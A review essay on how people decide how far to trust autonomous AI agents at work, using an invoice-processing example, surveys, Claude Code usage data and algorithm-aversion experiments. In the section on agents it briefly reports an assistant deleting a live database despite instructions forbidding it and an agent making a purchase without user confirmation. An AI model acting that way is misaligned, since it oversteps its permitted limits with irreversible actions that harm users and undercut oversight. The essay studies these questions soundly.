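# Transparency and track records as grounds for trusting autonomous AI systems at work

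## What does it mean to trust an AI system with a job?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, querying a database or sending messages, unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions. Anyone who gives an agent real work has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it may do without a person approving or correcting it. Two kinds of evidence can inform that decision. One is the agent's track record, which is the recorded outcomes of its past work on known tasks under known conditions. The other is transparency, which is the information people get about how the agent works, what it plans and what it did. Researchers were studying trust in autopilots and plant controllers decades before language models arrived, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

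A company might use an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier and compares the amount with the purchase order, which records what the company ordered and at what price. It then either posts the invoice for payment or holds it for a person. An accounts clerk is responsible for the result. She can recheck every invoice, check a few, or let the agent pay suppliers without review. If the agent makes a mistake, the company may pay for goods it never received, pay the same bill twice or pay a supplier late.

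### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would harm them. This definition draws on research on trust between colleagues. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Vulnerability is essential to this definition. A clerk who redoes every invoice by hand before payment can use the agent all day without trusting it, because its errors can only waste her time. Mayer and colleagues also treat trust as specific to a domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Similarly, the clerk may trust the agent to match amounts but not to change a supplier's bank details.

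Reliance means accepting the agent's work, delegating more of it, or leaving it unchecked. In *Trust in automation*, a review that psychologists still cite for its definition of trust, Lee and See (2004) classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Time pressure, workload and self-confidence affect whether trust leads to reliance. Trustworthiness is how well the system will actually do the job, whatever anyone believes about it.

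Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change while the other two stay the same. If the clerk has a backlog at the end of the quarter and passes invoices she would normally check, she is relying on the agent more, but her opinion of it hasn't changed. If the software vendor redesigns the screen to show a paragraph of reasons with every approval, she feels surer of the agent even though it makes exactly the same mistakes as before. If the company changes its purchasing rules and nobody updates the agent's instructions, the agent becomes less trustworthy, but her trust and reliance stay the same.

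*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to their causes, describes a case of that last kind. An agent handles a $45,000 invoice under a written procedure that exempts invoices below $50,000 from review by the purchasing department. The procedure is out of date, and current policy requires the review above $25,000. The agent finds that the supplier is approved and rated low-risk, and that the purchase order matches the amount. The supplier's record also carries a flag requiring purchasing review, but the procedure doesn't say to check that field, and the agent ignores it. A mistake like this is called a silent error because it sets off no alarm and passes the visible checks, so it gives the clerk no reason to revise her opinion.

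Psychologists have found similar gaps between what people report and what they do. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe people who say they trust a system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and it does not measure whether the trust is deserved.

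Some philosophers argue that people can rely on software but not trust it, because trust between people involves good will and a response to obligations, and software has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust anyway. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon." The choice of word matters little to the clerk, who has to decide what to leave unchecked either way. The objection does matter for one possible ground for trust, the motives of whoever is being trusted.

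### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, and how reliably that serves the user's goals. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use.

A track record is evidence of an AI agent's performance. If an agent handled 970 of the last 1,000 invoices correctly, a clerk who relies on it knows something about what it does, but not how it does it. Transparency mainly helps her understand the process. She might see, for instance, that the agent compares quantities as well as totals. Lee and See recommended that designers provide both, by showing operators past performance, including how it varied with circumstances, and intermediate results in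 a form they could understand.

People can also make mistakes when they infer one ground for trust from another. A long run of correct domestic invoices suggests a sound method, but it is no evidence that the system handles exchange rates correctly if none of the invoices was foreign. The inference can also fail in the other direction. In the *TRACE* case, each step looks sensible but the result is wrong because the agent was following a faulty procedure. Lee and See noted that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on a single ground.

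Purpose is harder to apply to software than performance or process. In Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people, one person judges another's trustworthiness by ability, integrity (keeping to principles one finds acceptable) and benevolence (wishing one well, apart from any profit in it). A junior employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to a skilled and honest manager if nothing suggests that she would protect him. Lee and See matched ability to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose. They reasoned that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so the designers' intent takes the place of benevolence.

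For the invoice agent, judging purpose means asking whether the vendor built it to catch overcharging or to clear invoices quickly, and whether the vendor had this kind of company in mind. A new system has no track record, so trust may have to start with its purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in it, and a sales brochure could presumably have the same effect.

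### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness on the task. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In single decisions, the corresponding errors are overreliance (accepting the system's work when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

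Suppose the agent processes 100 invoices and handles 90 of them correctly. Two clerks, Ruth and Omar, review the results, and each accepts 90. Ruth accepts exactly the correct ones. Omar picks his 90 at random, so on average 81 of them are correct and 9 are wrong.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work, accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong work, accepted (overreliance) | 0 | 9 |
| Correct work, rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 9 |
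| Wrong work, rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Right decisions | 100 | 82 |

If asked how far they trust the agent, both clerks could correctly answer "about 90 per cent", and their acceptance rates match. Yet nine bad invoices get past Omar and none get past Ruth. Omar would have done better to accept everything, since he would then have made 90 right decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes more generally that neither trust ratings nor counts of how often people agree with a system show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

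Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the distinction formal. They look only at cases where the person's own answer, y^H, differs from the system's, y^AI, and define the level of reliance as the probability that the final answer *a* is the system's:

γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

An ideally rational person with the same information would follow the system at some best rate, the best value of γ. Following it more or less often than that produces a "reliance loss", and following it at a given rate but in the wrong cases produces a "discrimination loss". If we apply this loosely to the clerks and give one point for each right decision, Ruth scores 100 and Omar 82. Since they accept equally often, the whole gap of 18 points is discrimination loss. By this definition Omar neither overrelies nor underrelies, because his rate is right,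 but if we count case by case, he does each nine times. Counting case by case is more useful for a company that pays its invoices one at a time.

The formal split is still useful in practice because the two losses need different remedies. Someone who follows the system too often or too rarely may not know how accurate it is, and can learn this from an overall track record. Omar already knows how accurate the agent is, so he needs information that distinguishes one invoice from another, such as a track record broken down by invoice type or a view of what the agent did with the invoice in front of him.

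Real people fall between the two clerks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. Most of the data came from older experiments in which the AI gave a verdict but took no action. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was correct. Ruth's figures would be 100% and 0%, and Omar's 90% and 90%. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some degree, but they mostly kept their first answer.

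Approving a faulty invoice is also worse than holding back a good one, because it loses money rather than delaying a payment and perhaps annoying a supplier. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test that includes building an AI tool to screen supplier invoices, therefore treats a missed fault as the more serious error and scores the share of faulty invoices caught separately from overall accuracy. Otherwise, a useless tool could look good. If ten invoices in a hundred are faulty, a tool that approves every invoice is 90% accurate but catches none of the faulty ones.

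All of this assumes that somebody can eventually establish which invoices were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense only for well-defined problems, where the goals and options are known and an answer can be checked. They imagine a hiker whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter and the hiker is hurt in a storm. Distance was the wrong thing to ask about. They make the same criticism of the framework of Guo and colleagues, which in their view works only once the decision problem is settled. Matching invoices is close to a well-defined problem, because someone can check whether the goods arrived at the agreed price. Choosing which supplier to drop is not well defined, so a high trust score for that decision has no clear meaning, whether or not the score is calibrated.

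### Why agents are harder to judge than advisers

An adviser's output has no effect until a person acts on it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a patch, a small correction to a program, to show what changes when an agent acts without review. If a developer reads the patch first, it has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will probably notice if it doesn't. If an agent commits the same patch unreviewed, the main concern becomes how severe a failure would be, because nobody will notice a subtle fault until the program breaks. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but its reasoning also applies to invoices, where an agent may be accurate enough to draft payments but not to send them.

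Agents also take many steps, and errors accumulate. If an agent needs ten steps per invoice and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 90% of invoices without an error. Pranav V and colleagues add that when several agents pass work along a chain, a person who checks only the last agent is relying on all the others without checking them.

Agents can also take actions that nobody can undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An average success rate counts these failures the same as a formatting slip. It also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. One of the paper's measures is calculated by running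 each task repeatedly, finding the success rate *p* on that task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of invoices and never on the rest scores 1. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice scores 0.64. Both are right 90% of the time, but the clerk could learn which invoices to take back only with the first agent.

The last difficulty is that much of an agent's work goes unobserved. Lee and See noticed an early form of this problem, in which operators can watch a system that supplies information without relying on it, but must let a system act to see how it behaves. Companies can partly get around this by running the new system alongside the old process and comparing results (parallel running), or by having the agent ask for approval before each payment. Even then, a good outcome may be weak evidence of how the agent behaved.

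Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on simulated jobs that included matching and posting invoices. In some runs, the system returned an unclear status after an agent acted, so the agent could not tell whether, for example, a payment had gone through. In 235 of 310 such runs, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried the action. When the action had in fact taken effect, agents completed 67 of 180 tasks, about the same as the 70 of 180 they completed when the status was clear. When it had not, they completed 14. A track record based only on completion rates in runs where the action had taken effect would not have revealed this problem.

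## What leads people to give an AI agent more freedom at work?

In surveys, most people say they trust AI agents with work that is routine or easy to check, and want to supervise the rest. There is less data on what people do once an agent is running, but the maker of one coding agent has published some. As users gained experience with the agent, they let it run without approval more often and also interrupted it more often.

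### What people say

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* reports a July 2025 survey of 603 people who help make technology decisions at organisations that had at least considered using agents. Lichtenberg's *HBR* (2025), an article for Fortune, names the sponsors as Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells business automation software. Respondents picked the statement that "best describes your organization's current level of trust in agentic AI". Only 6% chose full trust to run core processes, such as purchasing, from start to finish. Another 43% chose trust with limited or routine tasks only, and 39% chose trust for supervised uses or complex non-core processes. 8% chose no trust, and 4% did not know.

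These options overlap, because an organisation that lets an agent do routine tasks under supervision fits two of them. Only 9% of respondents said their organisation had fully deployed agents, so many were judging agents they had barely used. Workato also has an interest in the result, and its chief information officer cites the 6% figure in a foreword to argue that companies need "orchestration" software to make agents trustworthy.

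A newer survey covers autonomy more directly. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation already lets some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or will within a year. That was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. August had only 140 respondents, and each month's survey drew a separate, self-selected group from the readers and panel members of VentureBeat, a technology news site. A month is also a short time for so many companies to change their rules. However, the figure also fell among people with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of job roles doesn't fully explain the drop.

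Developers give similar answers. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. 59% said they were using AI agents in development or other work, up from 31% in 2025. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making unapproved system changes. The report paraphrases the question behind the 63%, and *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) words it as rarely or never allowing agents to complete tasks without human intervention. A developer who leaves an agent alone until it finishes, then reads every change, might answer the two versions differently.

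In October, Stack Overflow (2026) published a larger survey. It asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in the respondent's workflow, and 14,304 people answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
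| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers to get 87%, which it calls a huge increase from 31% a year earlier. Much of that total is heavily qualified trust, since it includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. The 6.6% is more informative about autonomy and is close to the 6% in the survey of business leaders, although the questions differ. Our World in Data cautions that people choose to take part in the annual survey and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see it.

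Outside software, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of staff who don't manage anyone. Peck notes that the survey measured stated trust, not whether anyone followed the AI's advice on an important decision.

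### What Claude Code users do

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands, mostly for programming. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval to let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that full auto-approval was more common among more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

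More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

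The agent's longest turns, or stretches of unbroken work, also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

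Claude Code partly limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A second dataset covered single actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. In that dataset, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. People may supervise complex work less closely because approving every step becomes impractical, not because they trust the agent more.

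More interruptions are also weak evidence of closer attention. Anthropic found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. The average interruption rate could even rise without anyone watching more closely. Suppose people who approve each action interrupt 1% of turns, because they can refuse at the prompt instead, and people on auto-approval interrupt 21%. If auto-approval grows from 20% to 40% of use, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide may be unrealistic, but a smaller one would still account for part of the rise.

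### Does trust accumulate?

Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". However, the study measured how much users relied on the agent, not what they thought of it. At least four other causes could produce a similar rise.

Auto-approval may become more common with experience partly because disappointed users leave. If 20 of 100 new users turn on auto-approval on the first day and never turn it off, and 50 of the other 80 give up on the product, auto-approvers make up 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. The people at the far end of the curve were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The published curve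 groups sessions by the user's experience, which leaves this possibility open.

Users may also be learning the settings. Manual approval is the default, so a new user who would happily let the agent run without it may not yet have found the option. Anthropic acknowledges that this could explain part of the change. A gradual rise is consistent with this explanation, since thousands of users would change the setting at different times.

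The tasks people give the agent may also have changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. If people are more willing to auto-approve a draft report than a repair to a working program, auto-approval would rise even if their trust in the agent stayed the same. The autonomy study's curve does not control for the type of task, so it doesn't rule out this explanation either.

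Finally, the models improved. It takes time to reach 750 sessions, so experienced users' sessions tend to come later and run on newer models. Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each new release if capability were the only cause. Better models are therefore unlikely to be the sole explanation for longer turns. However, this evidence doesn't test auto-approval, and users may take weeks to notice that a new model is better, which could hide any jumps.

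The data therefore don't rule out any of the four as a cause of the rise in auto-approval. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped supervising it. To show that trust accumulates, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session, include those who quit, compare similar tasks on the same model, and ask people how much they trust the agent.

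Anthropic, which sells the product, concludes that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its evidence shows that experienced users work without such approvals more often than new users, but not how many mistakes they miss when they do. However, approving every action may not catch many mistakes if people approve out of habit.

### Stakes and the ease of undoing a mistake

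Everett and colleagues organise research on trust in AI around six principles, which help sort the other influences. One is that people do not always rely on an AI they trust, and risk helps determine whether they do. Another is that trust depends on the particular system and its job, so the useful question is "Trust which AI to do what?"

Developers' use of AI is consistent with caution when stakes are high. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This may be partly because fewer developers do that work at all. The gap may also be closing. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October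 2025 and April 2026.

People sometimes trust AI more for higher-stakes work. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff, although a medical error can be far more serious than poorly written text. People may assume that medical systems have been tested more carefully, or that a doctor will check the result.

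There is less evidence on whether reversibility matters. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. People may be keeping agents away from such actions, but the figure may also be low because nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. People can also test software before releasing it. Checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, which Anthropic says could make trust grow more slowly, though it leaves open whether those fields will follow software. This is consistent with the finding that 48% of developers trust AI when they can easily verify its output.

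### The user's own expertise

Everett and colleagues report that people who are more competent with AI say they trust it more, but competence with AI is different from competence at the job.

In Anthropic's later study, Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task itself, from novice to expert. The agent typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. The pattern held when researchers controlled for the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, so different tasks and newer models are unlikely to explain it. Users rated intermediate or higher also succeeded more often, with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 28% to 33% of their sessions, compared with 15% for novices.

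At least in coding, people who delegated more per instruction generally got more out of it. But the measure is partly circular, because Claude judged expertise by signs such as how precisely users framed their directions, and a precise request gives an agent more to do before it needs to ask a question. A long chain of actions may therefore reflect a well-written prompt more than a decision to trust the agent.

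The executives in Charter's survey may be a counterexample. They have more experience than their staff but were twice as likely to trust AI over their own judgement. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey report, told Peck that AI is very good at executive summaries but less reliable on the specific problems that staff more often face. If he is right, executives may mainly see AI's work on tasks where its faults are hardest to notice.

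### Perceived intentions and blame

People judge an AI system's morality as well as its performance. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people strongly opposed autonomous weapons, largely because they saw the weapons as less moral than soldiers, even though they could be more efficient. In a comparison of 20 AI systems, performance was the better indicator of overall trust for tools such as Google Maps, while morality was the better indicator for systems such as killer drones. For an agent that handles invoices, performance presumably matters more, as it does for Google Maps. People also tend to rate flattering AI tools as more intelligent and more moral, so impressions of good intentions can mislead. None of this research measured how much autonomy people gave an agent at work.

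Everett and colleagues argue that people sometimes trust AI because it suits them, for example when it lets them avoid blame. In a simulated drone strike, people with AI assistance felt less responsible for their decisions than people without it. In a game that rewarded lying about a die roll, people were more dishonest when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. By analogy, employees have less reason to check an agent's payments if they can blame the agent for a bad one. If they will be blamed themselves, they may check even a very reliable agent.

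Fear of replacement could also lead people to restrict an agent that does its job well. In interviews with another 91 workers, Charter's researchers found that people who got better at using AI also saw more clearly how much of their work could be done without them. Peck reports that Elliott thinks executives mostly don't have this worry.

### The power to correct

Older experiments on forecasting suggest that people accept an imperfect system more readily if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts, for instance of students' test scores. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model that they knew made mistakes. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and being allowed larger adjustments made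 little further difference. Using the model more often made their forecasts more accurate, because it was better at the task than they were.

The experiments suggest that people wanted some control, but not necessarily much. An approval prompt or a stop button might also make people more willing to use an agent, whether or not they use these controls to prevent mistakes. But the participants could adjust a forecast before it counted, while someone who interrupts an agent may find that it has already sent a payment.

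## How do people judge an AI system from its successes and failures?

People rely less on a system after seeing it make mistakes, but the size of the drop often has little to do with the system's accuracy. In some experiments, people abandoned a statistical model that had just outperformed them. In others, they kept following a chatbot that was wrong every time, because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

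### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the tendency to choose a less accurate human over an algorithm. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used details of real students, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how each had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

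Some participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts for 15 students, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This happened in all four studies that varied what participants saw. In two of those studies, the task was instead to rank US states by number of airline passengers, and people's average error was almost twice the model's. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's results and a person's were among the least likely to choose the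 model, even though 610 of them saw it do better.

Participants were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

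Some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no results guessed that the model came within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, and people who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%. The payouts imply that the true figure was about 18%, so seeing the model err made people's estimates more accurate, even though it made their choices worse. Those who had seen both sets of results still rated the model slightly above themselves, guessing 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, close to the true gap of about four points. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so a small perceived advantage may not have been enough to make people choose the model.

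Participants in studies by Dietvorst and colleagues thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. These ratings suggest that some participants may have chosen a human because they expected the model to keep making errors that a person would learn to avoid. The data didn't support the idea that people choose a human in the hope of a perfect forecast, since participants in every condition thought the model more likely to be exactly right. In one study, among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

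An earlier set of experiments found a similar loss of trust. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked university students to judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve them.

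### Claimed and observed accuracy

A clerk who starts using an invoice agent usually knows the vendor's accuracy figure before she sees any results herself. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people combine a model's stated accuracy with the results they see. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 real speed dates wanted to see their partner again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. The researchers told some people that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and told others nothing. Halfway through, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

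The model gave everyone the same answers, so only the claim differed. In the first half, the claim accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After the feedback screen, this fell to about 1.4%. Paying some participants an extra 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

Two follow-up experiments varied the accuracy people observed. In the first, with 757 people, claiming that the model was 90% accurate rather than 60% still increased reliance after people had seen it be right every time, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it be right only 55% of the time. The second, with 1,042 people, used claims of 50% and 90% and observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100%. Claimed and observed accuracy both affected reliance, and the claim mattered even when people had observed 55% accuracy,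 perhaps because the two claims were further apart than in the first experiment.

Continuing to use the claim can be reasonable. People had observed only 20 predictions, while the claim came from a test on 500 other speed daters. If those daters resembled the cases at hand, the larger test deserved weight. But the clerk often can't tell whether the vendor's test invoices resembled hers.

In an exploratory analysis of their first two experiments, Yin and colleagues found that people tended to trust the model more if it had beaten their own score, except when it had fallen far short of the accuracy claimed for it. A vendor that promises 95% accuracy and delivers 80% may therefore lose trust it would have kept by promising less.

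This seems to conflict with the finding that people drop a model after watching it outperform them. The two experiments differed in at least two ways that could matter. Yin and colleagues gave the speed-dating participants two total scores and let them accept or reject each answer. The forecasters saw results one student at a time, including every miss, and had to use the model for all ten forecasts or none.

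### What has held up

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026. In most of them, participants' decisions had real consequences for the participants. Irlenbusch concludes that people have no general aversion to algorithms and no general preference for them. The review is selective and doesn't combine the results into an average effect, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

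Further experiments support the finding that people are reluctant to give up control. Irlenbusch reports that in an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, feedback on performance led people to rely on AI more but rarely ended their wish to stay in charge. In another experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be reluctance to delegate to anyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err still put participants off in one of the 2015 studies, where they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's and so had no control to lose.

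The idea that seeing errors generally drives people away has less support. Irlenbusch cites a forecasting experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which aversion to the algorithm fell as participants gained experience and learned how its performance compared with theirs. In an experiment by Chevrier and colleagues, people delegated mainly according to the payoff they expected, and the number and size of the errors mattered less. Chevrier and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a person, and lost money as a result.

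Most of this research studied novices. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Professionals may react differently, partly because they answer for the outcome. Irlenbusch cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to algorithmic advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of following it.

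### First impressions and missing feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to rely heavily on a chatbot from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of inaccuracy. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

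This matters for Anthropic's suggestion that its users' trust builds up steadily. People may already have a good deal of trust when they start, and experience then mostly gives them reasons to keep or withdraw it. In another of the experiments, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the language models more than the humans. Expectations can also carry over between tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students' use of an AI agent, cites research in which people revised their expectations of multi-purpose AI systems only cautiously as they moved from one task to another. If an agent does well on its first task, its user may expect too much of it on the second.

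Feedback strongly affected whether people learned from experience. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. The questions were hard (pretest scores averaged 47%, where guessing would give 50%), so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice unaided, whereas a clerk who knows her suppliers would catch more of it.

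She would still learn about some mistakes much sooner than others. If the agent posts an invoice to an account that doesn't exist, the software rejects it within seconds. If it pays for goods that never arrived, she may hear nothing until an audit. Her impression of the agent then depends on the errors she sees, which may not be its worst. Dietvorst and colleagues noted hopefully that people will be more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see it err, but that willingness is dangerous when an agent's errors go unnoticed.

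Outcomes can also mislead people. Irlenbusch describes an investment experiment by Germann and Merkle in which participants cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm produced them. But they had trouble telling skill from luck, which slowed their move to the better algorithm.

### How much one failure should count

In a simulated factory, Yin and colleagues report, Yu and colleagues found that people's trust in a quality-control system settled at a level that matched its accuracy fairly well, but that failures affected trust more than successes did. Greater weight on failures isn't necessarily a bias. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* compares people with a rational observer who learns by a standard formula, the Beta-Binomial model. If the observer's starting belief is worth *a* successes and *b* failures, then after *s* more successes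 and *f* more failures the expected accuracy is:

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose the clerk expects the agent to be 90% accurate, and her belief carries as much weight as if it rested on nine correct invoices and one wrong one. Another correct invoice raises her estimate to about 91%, and a wrong one lowers it to about 82%. The failure moves her estimate nine times as far because she expected it less.

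People can also react too little to an AI system's errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 among those who had seen three and $0.21 among those who had seen five.

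A tool that works 90% of the time is worth up to $0.45 per attempt at that reward, and one that works half the time is worth $0.25. The value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their ability to do so could explain low bids, but not why bids changed so little when one tool was almost twice as likely to work as the other. Beliefs about AI from outside the experiment might explain the small change, since ten demonstrations are not many. Irlenbusch mentions a similar result from Diecidue and colleagues, whose participants didn't distinguish enough between different probabilities that a machine's prediction was accurate.

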